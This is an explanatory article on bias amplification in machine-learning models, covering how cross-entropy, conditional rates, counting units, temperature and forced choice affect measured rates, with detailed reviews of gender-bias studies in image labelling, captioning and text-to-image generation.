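# Bias amplification: why behaviours that are rare in training data can become common in the trained model

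## What it means for a model to exceed a rate in its training data

Bias amplification is the tendency of a machine-learning model to show a pattern more often than the pattern appears in its training data. Researchers first measured it in systems that label and caption photographs, where the pattern was a link between an activity such as cooking and the gender of the person doing it. Language models can also amplify habits of writing, such as a stock phrase, a way of formatting, or words for creatures, which spread through the answers of OpenAI's models. "Bias" here means a lean in one direction, so the term covers harmless habits as well as harmful stereotypes.

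The dataset rate of a behaviour is the share of training examples that show it, counted in a stated unit such as whole answers or sentences. The model rate is the share of the trained model's outputs that show it, for stated prompts and sampling settings. A model amplifies a behaviour when the model rate is higher than the dataset rate for comparable inputs, and dampens it when the model rate is lower.

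The gap between the model's rate and the data's rate can be measured as a difference or as a ratio. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the rate in the data from the rate in the model's predictions. A model that scores zero is exactly as skewed as its data, so it may still be skewed. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) divides one rate by the other. The choice matters most for rare behaviours. Rises from 2% to 4% and from 60% to 62% are both two percentage points, but the first doubles the rate and the second increases it by only about 3%.

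Language models usually go through several stages of training, and a rate can change at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this prediction training on a smaller set of chosen example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers either fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers, or train the language model directly on the pairs, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Pretraining and SFT normally use the same loss function, and there is a simple argument that the model rate should equal the dataset rate under that loss.

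### Why equality is the natural expectation

The shared loss is cross-entropy. For each training example it charges the model the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the example actually contains. Take a behaviour that is either present or absent, with a rate of q in the data, and suppose the model gives it probability p. The average charge is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

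The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which equals zero only at p = q, and the curve rises on both sides of that point. With q = 2% and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.098 if the model also predicts 2%, 0.102 if it predicts 1%, and 0.149 if it predicts 10%. If it predicts 0%, the loss becomes infinite as soon as one example shows the behaviour. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, where only predicting exactly those values minimises the expected loss. Cross-entropy therefore penalises a model for exaggerating the rate.

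A writing habit is usually a property of a whole answer, though, while the loss is computed token by token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) group all possible answers into classes by any chosen rule. They prove that a model's confidence in its top class is calibrated if and only if no simple reweighting of that class would lower the loss. Suppose a base model gave 70% confidence to its most likely answer on questions where that answer was right 60% of the time. Reducing the probability of every wording of that answer would then lower the loss. They conjecture that no such easy improvement remains after training, provided the model can estimate before its first word how likely its answer is to fall in each class.

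Their experiments fit the conjecture. In more than 650 question-answering evaluations, with 50 sampled responses per question, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones. The experiments tested whether confidence matches correctness, so they support the mechanism but don't measure the rate of any writing habit.

The argument leans on several assumptions, and each can fail:

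- **Enough data and capacity.** The loss is lowest at the true rate if one may choose among all possible predictors. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) describes as folklore the belief that this carries over to a limited family of models. Hall and colleagues trained image classifiers with cross-entropy and still found amplification, in amounts that varied with the size of the model and of the training set, though they counted each classifier's single chosen label and not its probabilities.
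- **Sampling at temperature 1.** Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities when it picks a token. If one token decides between two options, a temperature T raises their odds (the probability of one divided by the probability of the other) to the power 1/T. At 0.7, a 2% option falls to about 0.4% and a 60% option grows to about 64%. At 0 the model always takes the more probable one.
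- **No later training.** Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and found the base and SFT versions better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) likewise treats calibration as a natural result of cross-entropy, from which later training may pull a model away.

The argument is also weaker for long answers, because the model is then continuing its own text, which differs slightly from anything in the data. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested base models of up to about 70 billion parameters and found that their output grew steadily less predictable as it got longer, while human text stayed level. Scale barely helped on prose. With a scaling exponent like the one they measured, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times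 as much data. This drift makes the text more random, so it matches the data less closely, but it doesn't favour any particular behaviour.

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked twelve released models for single random numbers from named distributions, at temperature 1. The distribution of the answers was often far from the one requested. They then fine-tuned the models with cross-entropy on numbers drawn from known distributions. On distributions and settings outside the training set, this typically reduced the error by a factor of two to four but did not eliminate it. It therefore seems fair to start by expecting a model's rates after pretraining and SFT to roughly match those in its training data.

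### Where in the data the behaviour sits

A model that copies its data perfectly can still seem to amplify a behaviour. For example, an SFT dataset of 50,000 examples might contain 1,000 that show some habit, a dataset rate of 2%. If 1,000 of the examples are requests for a story, and 900 of those show the habit, then the conditional rate, meaning the rate among examples of one kind, is 90% for stories and about 0.2% for everything else. A model with exactly these conditional rates shows the habit in nine stories out of ten, which is far above the dataset rate even though the model has amplified nothing.

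The model's overall rate then depends on what users ask for. If stories make up 2% of their requests, as in the data, the overall rate is 2%. If stories make up 10%, it is about 9%, even though the model and its conditional rates have not changed.

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, ran a similarly structured experiment. In a set of 50,000 small photographs labelled "animal" or "object", they relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made 3% of all labels wrong. The trained network called roughly 30% of new cats objects and largely left other animals alone, although no label identified any image as a cat. The effect disappeared when training stopped early or when they used a simpler network that could not distinguish cats from dogs. Cross-entropy cannot be the whole explanation, because Nakkiran and Bansal measured single decisions rather than probabilities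 and saw similar matching in decision trees, which do not train on that loss. But the result does show that a network can reproduce a behaviour at its conditional rate within a category that nobody had labelled.

The relevant categories are harder to spot in real data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the training images of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with the pictures it generated of people in 62 occupations. Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, an apparent amplification of the bias. The test prompts had no gender words, but many training captions did, especially when the person's gender was unexpected. For example, 68% of the examples of female mechanics had a gender word in the caption, against 30% for male mechanics. Among engineer captions without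 gender words, the share of women was 10%, the same as in the generated images.

Across all occupations, Seshadri and colleagues measured how much further the generated images lay from an even split than the training images did. The choice of comparison changed the answer a great deal:

| Training images and prompts compared | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation, short test prompts | 12.57 |
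| Captions without gender words, same prompts | 8.66 |
| Captions without gender words and closest in wording to the prompts | 4.35 |
| The original captions, used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure slightly understates the model's amplification, because a caption containing the word "female" largely determines the gender shown in the image. When captions without gender words were themselves used as prompts, the average amplification was 2.05 points. So most of the apparent amplification came from how the comparison was made, but a small part remained.

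Mahapatra similarly argues that prompts to language models mostly call for formal explanation, so outputs reflect the explanatory part of the training text, where headings and lists are common. This is plausible, but Mahapatra doesn't test it in the single-author preprint, and the outputs were sampled at temperature 0.7, which changes rates by itself.

### Counting by sentence, answer or word

The unit of counting can mislead just as badly. Suppose a verbal tic appears in 0.5% of the sentences in a dataset, and a model reproduces that rate exactly. If the tic occurs independently in each sentence, the chance that a 40-sentence answer contains it at least once is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. An auditor who counts sentences would therefore report 0.5%, a reader who counts answers would report about 18%, and both figures would be correct.

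Answer length affects the share of answers containing the tic for the same reason. At the same rate per sentence, the tic appears in about 5% of ten-sentence answers and about 33% of eighty-sentence answers. A model that writes longer answers than its training examples will therefore show the tic in a larger share of its answers, even if its rate per sentence is the same as theirs.

Independence is a simplifying assumption here, and real habits may cluster. An average of 0.2 tics per 40-sentence answer could mean that anywhere from 0.5% of answers are affected (if the tic fills every sentence of those answers) to 20% (if it never occurs twice in the same answer). Mahapatra suggests that headings and numbered lists do cluster, since one heading makes the next more likely. Mahapatra found that headings appeared on average about 169 times as often per 1,000 words in model outputs as in the reference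 text. This ratio is a poor guide to the share of answers with a heading, because one answer can contain a dozen.

### Larger majorities and promoted minorities

Some reports of amplification describe a majority that grew, and others describe a rare behaviour that became dominant. People often cite the first kind as if it explained the second.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a clear case of models amplifying a majority in their training data. The models were very small and were trained on mixtures of true statements and mutually consistent false ones. When false statements made up 60% of the mixture, the models assigned the false version a higher probability in 72.2% of test pairs, and at 80% they did so in 90.4%. This forced choice exaggerates the effect, because even a slight difference in probability counts as a full win for that pair, but the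 more common option gained, as one would expect.

A habit that goes from 2% of examples to 60% of answers has changed far more than one that goes from 60% to 72.2%. The first change multiplies the odds by more than 70, and the second by about 1.7. The usual cause of a growing majority is a rule that favours the likelier option, such as a low temperature, and it cannot produce the larger change. When the only alternative to a behaviour is its absence, such a rule raises a 60% rate but pushes a 2% rate towards zero. If a 2% habit does become the majority behaviour for comparable inputs, something must have favoured the habit itself.

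A behaviour can be a small minority in the training data and still be the most common single option. Suppose 4% of the answers in a dataset open with one particular phrase, and the other 96% are spread over hundreds of openings with less than 1% each. If the model in effect chooses among individual openings, rather than between using the phrase and not using it, and always takes the likeliest, it will use that phrase every time.

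## Gender bias in image labelling and captioning

Most of the first measurements of bias amplification were of majorities that grew larger. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested whether models that label photographs associate activities and objects with one gender more strongly than the training labels do. One task used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with the activity shown and who or what fills each role in it. For a picture of someone cooking, the model has to name the activity, the agent (the person cooking), the tool and so on. Zhao and colleagues kept 212 verbs for human activities, which left about 60,000 images. The other task used MS-COCO, a standard set of images of everyday scenes, and the model had to list which of 66 kinds of object appear and whether the person is a man or a woman. MS-COCO has no gender labels, so they took the gender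 from the five captions that people had written for each image, and dropped images whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman.

Both models scored the labels of an image jointly, so one label could affect another. For example, a model is more likely to label a hard-to-see object as a spatula if it scores cooking as the likely activity. The activity can influence the gender label in the same way.

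For an activity or object o and a gender g, the bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

where c(o, g) is the number of images that pair o with g. The score for cooking and women is therefore women's share of the cooks. To measure amplification, Zhao and colleagues took the gender that held more than half of the training images for o, and subtracted its training score from its score in the model's predictions on new images. The mean amplification is the average of these differences over all verbs or all objects.

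Women fill 66% of the agent roles in the training set's cooking images and 84% in the model's predictions. The figures of 33% and 68% in the paper's abstract are the gaps between women's and men's shares (roughly 66% minus 33% in the training set, and 84% minus 16% in the predictions).

| | Activities (imSitu) | Objects (MS-COCO) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Verbs or objects with any amplification | 45.75% | 65.67% |
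| Mean amplification where one gender had over 70% in training | 0.072 | 0.081 |

The average amplification of 0.050 across imSitu verbs reflects large increases in a minority of them. Amplification was well above average for cooking and for serving, where women's share rose from about 60% to 88%. Tuning went from 88% male to entirely male. Only 45.75% of verbs showed any amplification, so their average increase must have been at least 0.109, and more if other verbs fell.

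A model that labelled every image correctly would show no amplification, but the imSitu model got both the activity and the filler of a role right only about 24% of the time. How much the amplification matters depends on what kind of mistake produced it, which the bias score can't show.

### Which way the error runs

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, re-examined the MS-COCO predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released. They first objected to the 2017 measure's cut-off of one half. Men make up about 71% of the people in MS-COCO, so most objects appear mainly with men whether or not they have any link to men. Men appear in 56% of the images with an oven, so the measure counts ovens as a male object, even though 56% is below men's overall share and ovens therefore lean towards women. The trained model strengthened that lean, and men's share of the predicted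 ovens fell by 10 points, which the 2017 measure recorded as a reduction in bias.

Wang and Russakovsky also objected that the score mixes up two different errors. For keyboards, men's share rose from 70% in training to 83% in the predictions. This could happen because the model predicted keyboards too often in images of men, or because it labelled too many people as men in images with keyboards. They checked both possibilities against the true labels. Among images of men, the model predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of cases, compared with a true rate of 0.32%. Among images with keyboards, it labelled 78% of the people as men, when the true figure was 70%. The error was therefore in its gender predictions, and a better keyboard detector would not have fixed it.

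Their directional measure gives each kind of error its own number. Write A for the person's gender and T for the activity or object, with a hat for the model's prediction. For each gender a and task t, the change is

Gender to task: Δ = P(T̂ = t | A = a) − P(T = t | A = a)

Task to gender: Δ = P(Â = a | T = t) − P(A = a | T = t)

In both cases the measure compares conditional rates and holds the true label fixed on one side. The total is

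BiasAmp = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ [yΔ + (1 − y)(−Δ)]

where y is 1 if a and t occur together more often than chance would predict, that is if P(a, t) > P(a)P(t), and 0 otherwise. The sign flip means that a model also scores for weakening a link that was already weak. For instance, if men rarely paint in the training data, predicting even fewer male painters counts as amplification.

The table compares the measures on three small cases. The training counts come from examples in the paper, and the predictions in the first two rows are invented for illustration. The test images have the same make-up as the training images.

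| True labels | What the model predicts | 2017 measure | Gender to task | Task to gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 women paint, 10 of 40 men paint | Gender always right; calls 36 women and 4 men painters | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| The same | Activity always right; calls 36 of the 40 painters women, and 4 of the 40 others | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 20 of 30 women paint, 30 of 90 men paint | Gender always right; calls every woman and no man a painter | −0.60 | 0.33 | 0 |

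The 2017 measure gives the same score to a model that misjudges activities and a model that misjudges gender. It also has the wrong sign in the last row, where the model has turned a modest link between women and painting into an absolute one. Because men are 30 of the 50 painters in that row, the measure tracks men's share, and its score is negative because that share drops from 60% to zero.

Separating the two directions of amplification changes the interpretation of the original result because, at least in Wang and Russakovsky's experiment, the amplification came from guessing people's gender. They trained a network on the MS-COCO task five times with people visible, and again with people masked out. With people visible, gender-to-object amplification was 0.0009, with a margin of error of 0.0017, so there was no sign that the network exaggerated the link between a person's gender and the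 objects it reported. Object-to-gender amplification was 0.027, and it rose to 0.049 when people were masked and the network had to infer gender from their surroundings.

A simpler check cast even more doubt on the 2017 average. The released predictions labelled 75.6% of the people as men, when the true share was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky moved the decision threshold so that the two shares matched, and mean amplification on the test images, by the original measure, fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' own correction, which pulls the predicted gender ratios back towards the training ratios, had only reduced it to 0.021. Almost 87% of the MS-COCO objects appear mostly with men, so a slight general excess of "man" predictions registers as amplification for nearly all of them. The result suggests that the MS-COCO average reflects this general excess more than amplified stereotypes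 about individual objects. It doesn't rule out exaggeration for particular objects, because rises and falls can cancel in an average, and it doesn't apply to the imSitu figures.

Wang and Russakovsky also found that bias amplification can vary considerably between training runs that reach similar accuracy. They recommend reporting confidence intervals, which the 2017 figures lack.

### Captions

A captioning model can write "person", an option the labelling models lacked. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) took a network that writes a caption word by word and trained it further on MS-COCO images with roughly three men for every woman. They counted a caption as an error if it gave the wrong gender, but not if it used a neutral word.

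The network described 34.11% of the women as men, but only 4.23% of the men as women. Its overall error rate was 12.83% and rose to 19.30% on a test set with equal numbers of men and women.

The captions also exaggerated links between gender and objects. When people described someone with a motorcycle, they used a male word 40% of the time, while the network did so 81% of the time. For someone with an umbrella, people used a female word 40% of the time and the network 64%. These percentages include neutral words in the total, so part of the increase may come from the network writing "person" less often than people do.

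To find out what the gender words depended on, Burns and colleagues covered one patch of the image at a time and noted which patch, when hidden, lowered the probability of the correct word the most. For "man", that patch lay on the person in 40.4% of cases, compared with 17.5% for a randomly chosen point. The person clearly mattered, but in most cases the patch was elsewhere. When it fell on an object, the object was more often an umbrella, bench or suitcase for women, and a truck, couch or pizza for men.

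Showing the network equal numbers of men and women barely helped, with an error rate of 12.85%. Burns and colleagues suggest that this evens out the totals while leaving the pairings of gender with particular objects as uneven as before. Their own remedy, the Equalizer, adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy loss:

- The appearance confusion loss applies to copies of the images with the person blanked out. It charges the model for any difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman", because nothing in the picture should now favour either.
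- The confident loss applies to the full images. It charges the model when the wrong gender word has a high probability relative to the right one, but leaves it free to prefer "person".

The Equalizer cut the error rate to 7.02%, and to 8.10% on the balanced test set. The share of women described as men fell from 34.11% to 12.99%. Some of this gain came from using neutral descriptions more often. For men, neutral descriptions rose from about 21% to 36% and correct ones fell from 75% to 59%. For women, correct descriptions rose from 46% to 57%. The image patch that most influenced the word "man" was now on the person 51.1% of the time. When the person was blanked out, the Equalizer still produced almost two male captions for every female one.

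A caption can state a person's gender correctly and still use stereotypes in its other words. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, measured this by deleting the gender words and training a classifier to guess the gender from what remained. Each caption's score is the classifier's confidence if the guess is correct and zero if it is wrong. On a gender-balanced set, random guessing gives an average of 25 out of 100, since half the guesses are right at 50% confidence. Their measure, LIC, is the average score for the model's captions minus the average for human captions of the same images. Before comparing them, they replaced any word in the human captions that the model never uses, so that a richer human vocabulary wouldn't distort the result.

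Human captions scored about 39, so they already reveal gender through details such as dresses and baseball. All nine captioning models scored higher than the human captions, and the difference, called LIC, ranged from 3.7 to 11.8. The Equalizer had the highest LIC. Adding its two losses to the same network reduced gender errors from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8.

The directional measure accounts for this combination. The Equalizer relies less on the surroundings when it chooses a gender word, but the rest of the sentence then depends more on that word. In one of Wang and Russakovsky's examples, the original network described a man and a baby elephant standing in water, while the Equalizer described a woman in a bikini. They class this as a case where the gender improved but stereotyped errors appeared elsewhere in the caption.

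Hirota and colleagues' finding that every model amplifies gender bias is less certain than their ranking of the models. When they built the classifier on a fine-tuned version of BERT, a pretrained language model, it found more clues in the human captions, which then scored about 47. The weakest captioner's LIC fell to −0.8 and another's fell to 0.3. Scores varied by one or two points between training runs. The Equalizer still had the highest LIC, at 7.3.

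They also tried to separate the influence of the picture from that of the language. When they masked both the person and the most gender-linked object, the score of OSCAR, the most accurate captioner, fell from 48.5 to 39.0. That is still far above 25, and they conclude that the model's learned language patterns are a major source of bias. But the rest of the scene remained visible, so a kitchen or a sports field could still have given clues about gender. The masked score is also about the same as that of human captions of the full images, so the language patterns alone did not push OSCAR's score above the human level.

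### Image generators and unlike comparisons

Labelling and captioning studies can compare a model's output with human labels for the same images, or at least for images of the same kind. Image generators have no ready-made comparison like this, because users' prompts differ greatly from the captions in the training data. Seshadri and colleagues found that most of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion disappears when the prompts and captions are similar.

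The averages leave out occupations where the majority switched from one gender to the other. Choosing training captions by similarity to the prompt, with gender words still allowed, was enough to cut the average by almost half, to 6.76 points. This is partly because short prompts narrow a word's meaning. In the training captions, "president" includes the heads of companies, charities and basketball teams, but the model mostly drew heads of state when given a bare prompt.

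Amplification also depended on the wording of the prompt, even when measured against similar training captions without gender words. The prompt "a photo of the face of" an occupation gave an average amplification of 1.11 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but "a portrait photo of" gave 8.72. Generated images of attorneys were heavily male for the portrait prompt and mostly female when the prompt placed them "at work". Seshadri and colleagues think that subtler mismatches between prompts and training captions may explain the remaining amplification. But some amplification remained even when the training captions were used as prompts, and it was significantly different from zero both overall and for captions without gender words. The evidence therefore points to a small real amplification as well.

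This objection doesn't refute the earlier studies. Zhao and colleagues tested their models on images from the same collections as the training images, so a mismatch between prompts and captions can't explain the increased gender bias for cooking. The threshold and the direction of the error are more serious problems for labelling.

The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) still cites the uncorrected comparison between training images and generated images of engineers as an example of amplification. Other work measures amplification relative to the real world. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compares generated images with the US workforce. In occupations where most workers are women, the Flux models more often exaggerated the female majority, while the Stable Diffusion models more often reduced it. These results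 don't show whether a model departed from its training data.

Wang and Russakovsky had already shown that the choice of baseline can greatly change the measured amplification. They had a language model fill in pronouns for various occupations and scored the same completions against three baselines. Task-to-gender amplification was 0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against the text of Wikipedia, and −0.125 against US labour statistics. Only the Wikipedia text was part of the model's training data.

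Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested the link between gender balance in image data and in generated images on a much larger scale. They used automatic classifiers to label the gender of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and calculated women's share of social categories such as "sailor" and "homeowner". They then generated images for the same categories with two versions of Stable Diffusion. A linear fit on women's share in LAION-400M explained 63% to 64% of the variation in women's share between categories in the generated images.

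The training data is therefore a good guide to which gender each category leans towards, but this result doesn't show whether the model amplifies the imbalances. A model that multiplied every imbalance by the same factor would fit a straight line just as well as one that copied the data exactly. The unexplained third doesn't measure amplification either. Girrbach and colleagues counted captions with gender words, which introduces the same mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues identified, and Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B.

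Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, accept that the mismatch explains much of the apparent amplification, and they offer a cause for some of the rest. Image generators of this kind start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step the model estimates a direction that fits the prompt and another that ignores it, and a setting called guidance pushes the image further along the difference:

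guided direction = prompted + w × (prompted − unprompted)

A larger guidance weight w makes images fit the prompt better, but also makes them less varied and more typical of their category. Roos and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits whose background colour usually matched the digit. With low guidance and few steps, the colour matched less often in the generated images than in the training data, and with high guidance it matched more often. The models received the same digit labels in training and in testing, so differences between training and test captions cannot explain the change in how often the colour matched.

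The number of sampling steps had a similar effect. On the digits, the same model fell below the training rate with few steps and rose above it with many. Roos and colleagues suggest that a very large number of steps comes closest to what the model has learned, which would mean that the amplification comes from the model and that sampling with too few steps hides it. They also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer. As they increased the number of steps, without any further training, women's share of the portraits fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. This test can't establish amplification, because they had no matched training rate for lawyers.

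## Forced choices and easily learned features

A classifier can learn the right probabilities and still exaggerate a majority, because it usually has to choose one label for each image. Suppose that 66 of 100 photographs of people cooking show women, and that the person's gender is clear in half of the photographs and impossible to make out in the other half, with the same mix in each half. For each unclear photograph, the best estimate is a 66% chance that the person is a woman, so a classifier that must choose will always label the person a woman. It then labels 33 people as women in the clear half and all 50 in the unclear half, or 83% of the total.

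That is close to the 84% that Zhao and colleagues measured for cooking. But the even split between clear and unclear photographs is invented, so the match doesn't show that forced choice caused their result.

Forced choices distort the total because the most accurate strategy is to name the majority every time. On the unclear photographs, always answering "woman" is right 66% of the time. Answering "woman" at random in 66% of cases would keep women's share correct, but would be right only 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²).

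Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out the size of this effect for the most accurate classifier possible. They assumed two classes whose features follow bell curves of the same shape around different centres. The distance D between the centres, measured in standard deviations, expresses how well the features separate the classes. If the larger class makes up a share p of the data, its share of the predictions is

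predicted share = 1 − (1 − p) Φ(β + D/2) − p Φ(β − D/2), with β = −(1/D) log(p / (1 − p))

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a class that makes up 75% of the data, the predicted share is 79% at D = 2, 89% at D = 1 and 99% at D = 0.5. With two equally common classes, β is zero and the predicted share stays at 50% however poor the features are.

Leino and colleagues also tested four real datasets that roughly fit these assumptions, and the classifier over-predicted the larger class by 2 to 12 percentage points. They conclude that removing this kind of amplification always reduces accuracy. That follows for the ideal classifier, but real classifiers can be less accurate than the ideal one. The 12-point excess came from drug-use records, 78% of which belonged to the larger class. The classifier was right 75.6% of the time, less often than if it had always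 predicted the larger class.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

A language model faces a similar choice at every token. It computes a probability p for each possible next token, and the temperature T converts these into the probabilities from which it draws:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Two options at 66% and 34% become 0.4356 and 0.1156, which rescale to 79% and 21%. At T = 0.2 the larger option reaches 96.5%. At T = 0, called greedy decoding, the split is 100 to 0, as it is for the classifier.

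Temperature never changes how the options rank by probability, so it can't make a 2% habit the usual choice when the model either shows the habit or doesn't. At T = 0.5, such a habit drops to 0.04%.

A low temperature can instead make a rare option more common when its alternatives are numerous and even rarer. At T = 0.5, an option's probability rises exactly when it is larger than the sum of the squares of all the original probabilities. Suppose one opening has a probability of 4% and 192 others have 0.5% each. The squares sum to 0.64%, so the 4% opening's probability rises to 25%.

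Such a lead can also be hard to spot because models generate text one token at a time. Suppose 30% of answers open with "Certainly", and the other 70% open with "The" followed by any of several hundred words. Greedy decoding then picks "The", even though no full opening starting with "The" is nearly as common as "Certainly". So an auditor can't tell which phrases a low temperature will favour just by comparing how common the whole phrases are.

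All of this happens when the model picks its tokens. Returning the temperature to 1 restores the original split, unless training has already narrowed the probabilities.

### Correcting the totals

Each forced choice can be reasonable on its own while the total comes out wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore adjusted the labels of a whole test set together, using what they call corpus-level constraints. For each activity, the predicted share of men has to stay close to b*, their share in the training data:

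b* − γ ≤ (men labelled with the activity) / (men and women labelled with it) ≤ b* + γ

They set the margin γ to 0.05. Among all the labellings that satisfy every constraint, the aim is to find the one with the highest total score from the original model. An exact search over thousands of images at once is very hard, so they used Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces each constraint with an adjustable penalty:

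1. Set all penalties to zero and label each image separately, as the original model would.
2. Count the labels and work out the gender ratio for each activity.
3. Where a ratio breaks its limit, raise that penalty in proportion to the excess. Where the ratio is within the limit, lower the penalty, but never below zero.
4. Label every image again with the penalties included in the scores.
5. Repeat from step 2 until all the ratios are within their limits or 100 rounds have passed.

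If the model labels too many cooks as women, for example, a penalty of λ lowers the score of "woman" relative to "man" by λ in every cooking image. This flips the label only where "woman" had won by less than λ. The procedure assumes that the test images have the same gender ratios as the training images, but it doesn't use the test images' true labels.

On the test images, mean amplification fell by 40.5% for the imSitu activities, from 0.042 to 0.025, and by 47.5% for the MS-COCO objects. The models' scores for correct labelling barely changed, from 24.14% to 24.01% on imSitu and from 45.40% to 45.38% on MS-COCO. The procedure seems to have spread errors more evenly between men and women without reducing the total number of mistakes.

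Many ratios also stayed out of range. The number of broken constraints fell from 149 to 102 for activities and from 38 to 16 for objects, and men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. The method worked least well where the training data had little gender skew. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the bias there is in the images themselves, and a penalty that treats all images of an activity alike can't remove it.

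### When the group is easier to recognise than the class

Forced choice can amplify a bias without changing the model's probabilities, but training can also skew the probabilities themselves. Hall and colleagues studied this with artificial groups so that they could set the strength of the bias. They took small pictures of clothing, animals and other objects, and randomly labelled half of the categories positive and the other half negative. They then inverted some of the images, as in a photographic negative, with probability 1/2 − ε for positive images and 1/2 + ε for negative ones. At ε = 0 inversion is unrelated to the label, and at ε = 1/2 it predicts the label perfectly.

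When ε = 0.3, 80% of the normal images are positive and 80% of the inverted ones are negative. A network that classified images only by whether they were inverted would label every normal image positive and every inverted one negative. It would be right 80% of the time, and it would raise the rate of positive labels among normal images from 80% to 100%. The overall share of positive labels would stay at 50%, so checking only that share would miss the amplification.

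If a network ignored whether images were inverted and got a random 10% of all images wrong, it would label 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of normal images positive, which is below the true rate of 80%. Mistakes that follow the group amplify its link with the label, but random mistakes like these weaken it.

In the experiments, amplification was absent at ε = 0 and appeared consistently at intermediate values. For the clothing pictures, it generally grew with ε until the bias was nearly complete and could hardly increase further. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, complete bias led to slight dampening. A network trained only to detect inversion succeeded on 96% of those photographs and 100% of the clothing pictures, and each missed inversion weakens the link.

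Hall and colleagues then varied the networks' capacity by changing the number of layers, their width, and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In all three cases, amplification was lowest at medium capacity and rose for both smaller and larger networks, with the smallest amplifying most. The researchers suspect that small networks rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large ones can detect both the object and the inversion, and use the latter to make more confident predictions.

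Different networks had the highest accuracy and the least amplification. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, and it was highest at a weight decay of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, while amplification was lowest at 5.2 × 10⁻⁴. Developers who tune only for accuracy may therefore get more amplification than necessary.

The amount of data had a less regular effect. Hall and colleagues trained on between 10% and 100% of CIFAR-100, keeping the number of training updates the same. Beyond a certain size, more data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced less amplification, probably because the networks never learned the link between inversion and label.

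Amplification was strongest early in training. At ε = 0.3, networks quickly became accurate on images with their group's usual label but remained inaccurate on the others for much longer. Amplification declined as the networks learned to recognise the objects, though it rose slightly again near the end.

This suggested that the network picks up whichever signal is easier, and Hall and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. They first swapped the roles, so that the network had to report whether an image was inverted, while the object in it defined the group. The early amplification turned into early dampening, most of which disappeared later. They then blended a photograph showing the class with one showing the group. When the class photograph was more visible, the networks dampened the bias. As the group photograph became the more visible one, the dampening weakened and turned into amplification.

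Because of these two tests, relative difficulty is the best-supported explanation in the study, but the study's reasons for the V shape are still guesses. All the results come from two-way image classification. They are counts of the labels chosen, so they reflect both what a network had learned and the effect of forced choice.

### Many weak features

Inversion is a single strong clue, but Leino and colleagues found that many faint clues can also bias a classifier towards one class, even if both classes are equally common. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of examples.

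In one artificial dataset, each of the two classes had one reliable feature, and 1,000 noisier features all pointed towards just one of the classes. The ideal classifier would give the noisy features little weight and predict each class half the time. The trained classifier gave them too much weight and predicted the favoured class about 74% of the time.

The inflated weights produced a tilt only because the constant had not fully adjusted to them. With data of this kind, any set of weights produces an even split as long as the constant puts the cut-off halfway between the two classes' average scores. The tilt shrank with more training data and appeared only when the weak features were noisy enough. Logistic regression trained with a different optimiser tilted less, and in fewer situations.

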